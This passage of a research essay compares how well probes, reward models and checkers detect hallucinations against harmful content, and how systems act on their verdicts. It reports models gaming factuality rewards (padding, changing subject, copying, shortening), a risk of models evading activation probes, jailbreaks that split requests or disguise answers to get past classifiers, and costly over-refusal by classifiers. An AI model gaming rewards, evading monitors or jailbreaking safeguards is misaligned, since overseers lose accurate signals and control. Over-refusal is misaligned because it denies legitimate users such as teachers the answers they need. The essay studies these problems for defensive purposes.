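Suppose a biography states that Berg taught in Lund when she taught in Uppsala. Both cities are real, so there is no invented name to detect. Obeso and colleagues describe such errors as the main limitation of checking individual items. Their labels sometimes cover a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", so the probes get some training on false links between real people, places and institutions. They don't report how many of these errors the probes catch.

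Cheang and colleagues measured a related type of error, such as completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city strongly associated with him. To identify these errors, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence. They classed a wrong answer as an association error if blocking changed the model's predicted answer more than it did on average for correct answers.

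The paper's best probe on Llama-3-8B had an AUC of only 0.69 for errors of association, compared with 0.93 for the other errors. These probes appear to read the activations just before the model answers. A probe that reads the sentence after "Chicago" has been added might do better, because the whole claim would then be available to compare with stored knowledge.

Errors of association are most common for well-known subjects. They made up about 29% of all errors in the top third of the popularity range and about 1% in the bottom third. A probe's reassurance may therefore be most misleading for the people and places that users ask about most often.

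### Truth, familiarity or style

A probe that reacts to unfamiliar names can seem to detect falsehood. Cheang and colleagues tried predicting errors from the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page alone. The AUC was 0.87 for errors that didn't come from an association and 0.48, no better than chance, for those that did. They conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

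The labels in Obeso and colleagues' study may add to this tendency. An item counted as invented if the search couldn't confirm or refute it, so the probe could learn from true but obscure facts to treat obscurity as a sign of invention. It would then wrongly flag accurate answers about little-known people.

Detectors can also rely on shortcuts in the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that a probe can score well by recognising the question's subject if the model is strong in science and weak in history, or by learning that questions with two possible answers are easier to get right. They find that existing methods rely heavily on such shortcuts, which may fail with different questions.

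Probes may also be picking up on wording. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 on the popular HaluEval benchmark from comparing the wording of correct and false answers, without using any activations. The probes in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions, which is therefore weak evidence that they detect falsehood. On HaluBench, where the wording comparison was no better than chance, two kinds of trained probe still reached about 0.91.

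In the same paper, all 22 methods performed close to chance on RAGTruth, the dataset where Rathmayr and colleagues reported 0.88 to 0.89. One likely reason is the amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 examples, about 400 of them for training, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 and limited how much the probe could memorise. This may not fully explain the difference, because 400 examples were enough on HaluBench.

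*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way a statement is written affects how well a model's activations separate true from false. On simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs of at least 0.96. The scores fell when the researchers added typos, rearranged the word order or translated the statements. They trained new probes on the altered text, so the drop was not just a result of using old probes on an unfamiliar format. The less a statement resembled the model's training text, the less clearly the activations separated true from false.

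Other experiments are harder to explain by familiarity or style. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a very small model answered "yes" whether or not a conclusion followed from its premises. A probe on the same model separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.90, even when the two contained nearly the same words in a different order. The probe must have used more than word choice, although the experiment tested logic, not facts about the world. Obeso and colleagues' results on mathematics also suggest that their probes detect more than unfamiliar names, though the probes could be detecting the model's general uncertainty.

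Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, which suggests it had learned more than the style of its training set. But these probes were close to chance, with AUCs of about 0.55, when a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together did well on this too, so the activations contained the relevant signal, but training on ordinary true and false statements hadn't been enough to find it.

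Even a probe that transfers well may measure something other than truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) moved truth probes from plain text to chat conversations and got AUCs of 0.92 and 0.99 on two models, but it warns that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites work that found truth probes more fragile than researchers had assumed.

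The two sets of results are compatible if a probe's signal depends on what the probed model has learned. A statement about a well-known city can be compared with facts the model has stored, so the probe can often tell whether it is true. The model has stored little about an obscure botanist, so the probe can at best detect that she is unfamiliar. If the model learned a false date from several websites, a statement with that date would match what it stored, and the probe would classify it as true.

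## What reward models show about scoring safety and factuality

Llama Guard and VeriScore differ in too many ways for a comparison of their results to show much about whether harm or truth is easier to judge from text. Reward models allow a closer comparison because developers often want one model to judge both. A typical reward model reads only the prompt and the answer and looks nothing up, so if the five premises are right, it should judge safety better than factuality.

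Developers train most reward models on pairs of answers in which people or language models have marked the better one. If the two scores are r_1 and r_2, the reward model's estimate of the chance that the first answer is better is

exp(r_1) / [exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)].

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, the standard Bradley-Terry formula puts the chance that the first is preferred at 73%. Training raises this probability for the answers marked as better. An answer may be better because it is safer, more accurate or clearer, and a single score has to reflect all of these.

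### Picking the best of four answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on six skills, with 475 prompts for factuality and 450 for safety. Each of these prompts has one right answer and three wrong ones. A reward model succeeds if it gives the right answer the highest score, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The paper also tested general language models by asking them to rate the answers or pick the best.

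| Scorer | Safety | Factuality | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.3% | 69.9% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.9% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.5% | 82.7% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.3% | 82.9% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 56.8% | 33.1% |

The 25 top-scoring models that Malik and colleagues list all did better on safety than on factuality. They averaged 89.8% on safety and 72.3% on factuality, and the gap ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4.1 to 29.5 points for a small Llama-based reward model.

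But missing facts can't be the only cause of low scores. The last column covers precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Every listed scorer did worse on these than on factuality, even though a short program can check them from the text alone.

### Larger scorers and different training data

If arbitrary facts take up storage, as premise 3 implies, a larger scorer should be better at scoring factuality. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of several sizes on the same 26 million pairs of answers and tested them on RewardBench 2.

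| Base model | Parameters | Safety | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 84.4% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 89.1% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 92.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 94.0% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 87.3% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 93.1% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 96.7% | 84.6% |

Whether size helps factuality more than safety depends on the measure. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, factuality rose by 21.6 points and safety by 9.6, but safety had less room to rise. The largest model made 62% fewer errors on safety and 52% fewer on factuality, and the Llama models show the same pattern. In both families, the smallest model did better on safety than the largest did on factuality, although the largest Qwen3 model has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest.

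Training data also strongly affects the gap between safety and factuality scores. Malik and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on two public collections of paired answers. The model scored 86.7% on safety and 75.4% on factuality with one collection, and 92.0% and 62.5% with the other. Changing the data alone widened the gap from 11 points to 30.

Two papers from 2026 show that a scorer has to learn to judge safety too. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), an ordinary reward model built on the smallest Qwen3 scored 37.5% on factuality and 21.6% on safety, which is worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues got 84.4% on safety from a model of the same size and family, so size can't explain the low safety score. In *VERA* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge's safety score fell from 81% to 50% after further training on general judgments and preferences with no safety objective,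 while its factuality score rose.

Factual labels took extra work because Liu and colleagues required annotators to use a search engine whenever a comparison involved checking facts. In a small experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points. When annotators also had search engines, language models and written guidance, their labels raised it by 3.2 points. Liu and colleagues don't report how much of that gain came from factual questions.

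### How the two tests differ

The safety and factuality tests in RewardBench 2 differ in more than subject matter. In every safety item, the right answer at least partly declines the request, and the three wrong answers comply. A scorer that simply rated refusals higher would do very well without assessing harm. It would also lose no points for rating refusals of harmless requests higher, because the safety test has no items where complying is right.

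The wrong answers may also be recognizable by their style. Most recent models refused these requests correctly, so Malik and colleagues had to get some of the wrong answers from weak models, from models with few safeguards, or by jailbreaking. They also left out categories where people disagree about what a model should do, so the safety test has fewer disputed cases than real moderation.

Two language models produced the factuality labels, without research into each claim. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. Malik and colleagues discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of them. Because language models share many errors, some of the remaining labels are probably wrong, and a scorer with better information would lose points on those items.

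The benchmark kept only items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the labelled answer, yet Claude got only 73.3% when tested as a scorer. During labelling, Claude was asked which answer was most accurate. In the test, it was asked which was best or for a rating from 1 to 10. Much of its shortfall therefore probably came from giving weight to other qualities, not from lacking the facts. The same may be true of other general models on the list.

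The test makes factuality look easier to score than it is, because many of the wrong answers came from models that Malik and colleagues had told to insert subtle errors. Scorers were worse at detecting ordinary mistakes, which are most of what a checker in a product has to catch.

The consistent gap is some evidence for premises 1 and 2, but its size depends so much on the training data and the design of the items that it can't be used to measure how much harder factuality is.

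### From scoring answers to training on the scores

A developer can use a reward model's scores to pick among finished answers or to train the model that writes them. RewardBench 2 predicts how well a reward model picks answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests, and the correlation between the results and the benchmark scores was 0.87. The benchmark predicted training results less well. Reward models with quite different benchmark scores trained a model about equally well, but performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the model being trained. So even if a scorer reads only text, how well it works for training can depend on the generator.

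Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a model on scores. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6, so training makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the last two less likely.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because exact checks can supply the scores, but training on such tasks doesn't make models more factual. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared ordinary models with counterparts trained to reason at length and found far more hallucinations in the reasoning models on three tests. They suggest that rewarding only the final answer doesn't penalize false steps along the way. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also learns nothing, because all its attempts score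 zero and none is above average.

Their remedy is to score each sentence of the reasoning as well. A language model gives a sentence 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. They then add the average to the score for the final answer. The developer therefore again needs a reference for every training question.

### Meta's three-part reward

For long answers to open questions, Chen and colleagues at Meta used VeriScore, which searches for evidence on each claim, as part of the reward. If an answer makes T claims and the search supports F of them, its reward is

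F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W.

The F/(T + 1) term is close to the share of supported claims, which the researchers call precision. The λ term rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. This discourages irrelevant answers. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count, and an answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

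The "+ 1" was there to avoid dividing by zero, but it also slightly favours longer answers. An answer whose only claim is correct gets 1/2, while an answer with 27 correct claims out of 30 gets 27/31, or 0.87. Under plain precision, the single-claim answer would have scored higher.

Chen and colleagues introduced the other terms because models were raising precision in ways that didn't improve their answers. One way was to write less, since a single correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. Another was to change the subject. For example, when asked who Leon Wildes was, one model in training described him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

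Llama 3.1 8B was trained with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o judging which answer was better.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
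| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance as their main model, so its λ was zero. Its rate of unsupported claims was 23.1 percentage points lower than the untrained model's, and it made 23% more supported claims.

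In this comparison, rewarding precision alone made the answers less useful, though not less detailed, since the number of supported claims rose. The version with the best precision did worst when GPT-4o judged the answers, because it padded them with general statements that were true but irrelevant. A developer who looked only at the factuality score would have chosen that version.

The reward also took a lot of computation. The models that extracted and verified claims ran on 32 high-end processors, while training and writing the answers took 40. The final evaluation also used VeriScore, although with different underlying models, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

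### An attempt to repeat the results

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be more factual, including Meta's, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. When they applied each method to the same Llama model, none made it significantly more factual overall, except for a small gain from Meta's method when they excluded irrelevant claims from the scoring.

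That is weak evidence against Meta's result, because Amatya and colleagues gave the method only a tenth of the original training and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In Meta's own set-up, precision on biographies rose by about one point and the number of supported claims fell, though a longer run might have done better.

The analysis of the rewards is more informative. Under Meta's reward, biographies with more true but irrelevant claims scored higher because the precision term outweighed the relevance term. The trained model included such claims in 36% of its biographies. But that was at the low end of the range for methods that wrote long answers, so the short run doesn't show that training made them more common.

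Another method, FAITH, used training examples and a reward suited to short questions. The trained model wrote one-sentence biographies that averaged 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision of any method on biographies.

Amatya and colleagues also had two people check 300 of VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Used as a reward, VeriScore would therefore penalise many true claims for which the search found no support. Training on it could teach a model to avoid obscure claims even when they are true.

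Other researchers have found similar problems. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to avoid errors by giving brief or uninformative answers, and rewarding them for including more claims involved a trade-off with accuracy. When a model has documents to work from, it can raise its score by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as another form of gaming the score and cites evidence that readers of AI search results find answers less useful when they contain more copied text.

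### One point for an answer without contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages. The answer gets 1 if the model finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. An admission of ignorance counts as free of contradictions, so it gets 1.

To save time, they collected up to ten web pages for each training question in advance, so the check searches only those pages. The check also skips splitting the answer into claims. As a result, it could process two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

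The table compares rewards for Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is the share of unsupported claims in long answers and the share of questions answered wrongly in short ones. AlpacaEval, in the last column, tests general helpfulness.

| Reward | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Language model's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
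| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| One or zero, using retrieved pages | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Of these rewards, only the quality rating was based on the text alone, and it made long answers less factual. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. But the prompt asked the judge about quality in general, so the experiment doesn't show how well a text-only judge would do if asked only about truth.

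The improvement on short questions came largely from declining to answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, the trained model declined 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. The model had learned hardly any new facts but had become better at declining questions it would have got wrong, a skill that can carry over to questions absent from the training data.

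Long answers changed in a similar way. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only slightly, from 8.8 to 8.6.

The reward still favours short answers. If each claim in an answer has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has a 74% chance of containing no errors, and one with 30 claims has a 40% chance. Chen, Asai and colleagues limited this effect with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In one test with a weaker penalty, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty restored the detail.

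This check also misses invented claims that none of the retrieved pages mention. Such claims apparently didn't become more common, since the tests counted unsupported claims as hallucinations and the hallucination rate still fell. An increase might have been expected, because Song and colleagues had found that search results contradict few claims and leave many unsettled. The pages may have covered the training questions unusually well, since Chen, Asai and colleagues found them by searching for the content of a known answer.

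### Probes as a cheaper reward

Searching for evidence on every answer is expensive when training requires many thousands of answers. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Goodfire, replaces the search with probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B. Training the probes still required search, because Gemini 2.5 Pro looked up claims to produce the labels.

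To find errors, their system uses one probe to pick out names, dates and other details that could be false, and another to estimate whether each one is invented. When it flags a detail, the system prompts the model to keep, withdraw or correct the statement. Two more probes score the repairs, one for withdrawals and one for corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by a language model's ratings of whether the repair is readable and on topic.

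Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* estimates that grading each repair with its method costs about a ninetieth as much as using the search-based grader. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the paper estimates that Gemini with search would have cost about $344,000.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, mostly through repairs inserted into the answer as the model wrote it. The trained model on its own hallucinated only 10% less than the original. Inserting the repairs made its later claims more accurate, which accounted for another 35 percentage points, and the repairs themselves accounted for the remaining 13. The same monitoring and inserted repairs reduced hallucinations by about 31% in the original Gemma, without the training.

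The probes detected only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, withdrew 36% and failed to handle 42%. Out of 100 hallucinations, it would therefore have corrected about 12 and withdrawn about 20, leaving about 68. The 58% figure is higher than this combined 32% because the inserted repairs also prevented later errors.

The trained model achieved the 10% improvement while making almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), and Gemini rated its answers better 50.9% of the time. Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final measurements, so any consistent errors in its judgments would affect both.

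### Whether training spoils the checker

A model could defeat a probe by changing its activations so that they no longer reveal a made-up claim. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processes the text that the model in training writes, so changes to that model's activations can't affect its reward.

They then tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model. Using the probes to choose the best of 32 possible repairs gave essentially the same success rate with the trained model's activations as with the frozen copy's. Goodfire concludes that training changed the model's behaviour much more easily than its representations. However, the comparison used only one training run of 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that a model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

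A frozen checker can still reward the wrong text. When Meta's model started listing facts about immigration law, VeriScore checked claims as well as before and the facts were true, but the score no longer measured whether the answer was any good. Amatya and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they used each method's reward to score every method's answers. The reward from one method, FLAME, scored the untrained model higher than the model FLAME had trained.

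Safety rewards can go wrong in the same way, since a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. A scorer that always preferred refusals would do well on RewardBench 2's safety test but would be a bad reward. Developers can correct for this by adding harmless requests that the model should answer, as Anthropic and Meta did when they built their harm classifiers.

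## Acting on a verdict: blocking rare exchanges and correcting common errors

A harm classifier could be more useful than an equally accurate factuality checker, because a verdict's usefulness also depends on what the system can do with it. The system can reasonably refuse when someone asks for help with a chemical weapon, but refusing makes less sense when a biography of Anna Berg contains one wrong date, because the reader wanted the biography and most of it is true.

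AWS's harm filters can block an answer. *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also describes a report-only mode for testing their settings. However, the AWS factuality check that translates a document into logical rules never blocks anything. According to *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it returns its findings to the application, which can then show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for clarification.

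### Counting the flags

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in the background on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. At that rate, refusing every flagged exchange would block 500 in a million and leave the other 999,500 unchanged.

Suppose a long answer contains 40 checkable details, 4 of them invented. The best probes for invented names and dates catch about 70% of them at a 10% false positive rate. On average, a probe with those rates would flag 2.8 invented details and 3.6 true ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of the 36 true details is 0.9^36, or about 2%.

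An answer with 40 details, all of them true, would have a 98.5% chance of getting at least one flag. To flag only 0.05% of such answers, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 80,000 details.

These calculations use different units: the 0.05% is a share of whole exchanges and includes correct flags, while the 10% is a share of true details in answers to prompts that asked for as many specifics as possible. A probe's errors also probably aren't independent. It might flag many true details about an obscure botanist and none about Einstein, in which case more than 2% of answers would have no false flags. The comparison therefore shows that the value of blocking depends on how common the fault is and how much good material surrounds it, but it can't show that harm classifiers are more accurate. Even a perfect detector would flag the answer with four invented details, and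 blocking it would lose 36 true ones.

The same imperfect detector is more useful if the system acts on individual details. The table gives averages for the 40-detail answer and assumes every lookup is correct.

| Response to flags | True details left | Invented details left | Lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Block the answer if anything is flagged | Almost always 0 | Almost always 0 | 0 |
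| Remove each flagged detail | 32.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Look up each flagged detail and remove inventions | 36 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

Removing the flagged details would cut the share of invented details from 10% to 3.6%, but would also remove a tenth of the true ones. Looking up the flagged details before removing any would keep all the true ones, and would take 6.4 lookups instead of the 40 needed to check every detail.

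### Stopping when a probe fires

Obeso and colleagues tried stopping the whole answer on the short factual questions in SimpleQA. Their system checked the probe's score for each token as the model wrote. If any score passed a threshold, the system stopped the model and output a reply such as "I don't know".

Adding the probe to Llama-3.3-70B raised accuracy on the questions it answered from 27.9% to 50.4%, but reduced the share of questions it answered from 76.1% to 19.1%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would get about 212 right and 549 wrong without the probe, and about 96 right and 95 wrong with it. The probe therefore removed 55% of the correct answers and 83% of the wrong ones. On four other models, it removed between 46% and 71% of the correct answers.

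Obeso and colleagues call this trade-off impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness, but that depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The system gave up 116 correct answers to avoid 454 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a correct one. Someone asking about drug doses might well accept that trade-off.

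A SimpleQA answer usually contains one fact, so stopping it loses little besides that fact. In the 40-detail example, the detector flags 16% of all details. If the invented details were scattered at random, the first flag would come at about the sixth detail on average, and stopping there would lose most of the answer.

### Rewriting the false parts

A correction can fix an error without changing the rest of the answer. For example, the correction feature in Microsoft's groundedness check can change a single unsupported detail.

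*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects open-ended answers. Like VeriScore, it searches for evidence on each claim. It then estimates the probability that the claim is true, taking into account how the pieces of evidence support or contradict one another. A language model receives the claims with a probability of 50% or less, along with the evidence on the false ones, and rewrites the answer. It is supposed to correct false claims and omit unverified ones. The system keeps the new version only if more of its claims have support.

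The average share of supported claims rose by 21 percentage points on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. But the same checker guided the rewriting and measured the results, so its mistakes could have inflated the gain.

Human reviewers found more mixed results in 30 answers, which averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones. FactCorrector fixed 67% of the wrong claims, but it preserved only 61% of the correct ones and failed to preserve 28%. The rest were partly preserved or invalid. On average, it fixed roughly 1.6 errors and lost 1.2 correct claims per answer.

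Rewriting an answer can add errors to it, which a refusal can't do, and the risk is higher when the answer contains few errors to begin with. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave FactCorrector 100 true claims, each with both supporting and conflicting evidence. A separate model judged that the rewritten claim kept its meaning in 87% of cases when FactCorrector ran on Mixtral, but only 60% when it ran on Llama. On history answers that were already mostly accurate, FactCorrector barely changed the share of supported claims. Four other methods, each tried with four models, lowered that share in 12 of the 16 combinations.

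FactCorrector also needs many model calls, because the number grows with the number of claims multiplied by the number of retrieved passages. With 40 claims and 100 passages, it could need around 4,000 calls. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a version of IBM's Granite Guardian classifier to write a correction in one call. This version made answers more accurate too, but by less than FactCorrector did.

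### Hiding or marking doubtful claims

A system that flags a claim as doubtful but can't identify the right answer can make the claim less specific. For example, it could change "born on 3 May 1854" to "born in the 1850s", which is true of Berg whether she was born in 1851 or 1854.

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared this approach with several others. They showed biographies written by ChatGPT to 148 employees of one company. The biographies averaged 34 factual claims each, about 15 of them wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

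| Version of the biography | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia | Trust in the system, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Errors highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Errors removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Errors made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

Highlighting the errors gave the worst judgments. They were statistically significantly worse than with the two versions that hid the errors, but not than with the unmarked version, so the experiment doesn't show that highlighting is worse than doing nothing. The task may also have favoured hiding, because a false statement is easier to reject if it doesn't appear in the biography. People had labelled the errors, so the detector was close to perfect, whereas a real one would also hide some true details.

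Marking phrases by how factual they seem leaves the decision to the reader. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), participants preferred answers with every phrase coloured by its factuality score, and found them easier to check than unmarked ones. Showing the scores also raised participants' trust.

A simple confidence label has much less effect on how people judge an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about plant care, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high confidence at 3.77 on average, compared with 3.62 for those labelled low confidence. They rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, an equally small gap. In separate interviews, one person took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the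 answer.

A stronger warning can make people too cautious. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain text reduced reliance on wrong answers but made people more likely to reject correct ones. Links to sources may help more. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which a model's explanations increased reliance on both correct and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

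Marks may also work better if they explain what could be wrong. In *U-Lens* (2026), Mei, Liu and colleagues gave 18 people two long answers and five checks to use on each. In one answer, every sentence had a low, medium or high confidence label. For the other, a tool ranked the doubtful passages, described the possible error in each and suggested how to check it. Participants used an average of 0.13 checks on passages without errors with the tool, compared with 1.75 with the labels, and took an average of 22 minutes instead of 29. Their final judgments were right 72.5% of the time with the tool and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference could be due to chance.

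One participant said there was "no way" they would check for a factual error in a sentence the tool hadn't marked. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume a system has verified everything it left unmarked. The danger is greatest with detectors based on agreement, which miss the errors a model repeats consistently. In the 40-detail example, a reader who checked only the marked details would miss an average of 1.2 inventions among the 33.6 unmarked ones.

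### Attackers and the cost of a miss

Harm classification is harder in another respect, because some people deliberately try to defeat the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past Anthropic's first design. One splits a forbidden request into pieces that look harmless separately, and the other makes the model disguise its answer. Such attacks usually make the answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The gap between these results suggests that people could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

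Attackers can also keep trying and share whatever works. After an average of 27 hours' work, testers found four jailbreaks that got a rebuilt version of the first design to answer every test question in detail. Experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for the design that used a small classifier followed by a larger one, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A classifier's recall on known attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of its recall on new ones.

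Most factual errors, such as an invented birth date for Berg, are not attempts to fool a checker. A test on a representative sample of errors should therefore be a better guide to later performance than it would be if an adversary were choosing the errors. But people can ask for false news stories or publish false pages for a search-based checker to find, and training a model against a checker can reward text that exploits the checker's weaknesses.

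A missed violation can also do far more damage than a typical factual error. Once someone has working instructions for a biological weapon, a later correction won't help. Marking the dangerous passage won't help either, because the person wants to use it. A wrong birth year usually does little damage, but a wrong drug dose can be dangerous. One answer in Warren and colleagues' experiment gave a starting dose of labetalol five times the correct one. A system could fix that answer by changing a few numbers, but missing the error could seriously harm a patient.

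Strict harm classifiers also affect legitimate users. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first system's refusal rate of 0.38%, or 3,800 refusals per million exchanges, limited its practical use. The rate can also be much higher for some people than the average. The newer system refuses 0.05% of exchanges overall, but if 1% of exchanges concerned chemistry and biology, and all of its flags fell on them, it would refuse 5% of those exchanges. Some of the refusals would be justified, but a chemistry teacher could still lose far more useful answers than the average suggests. By contrast, when a factuality checker wrongly marks a true date, the reader does one unnecessary lookup.
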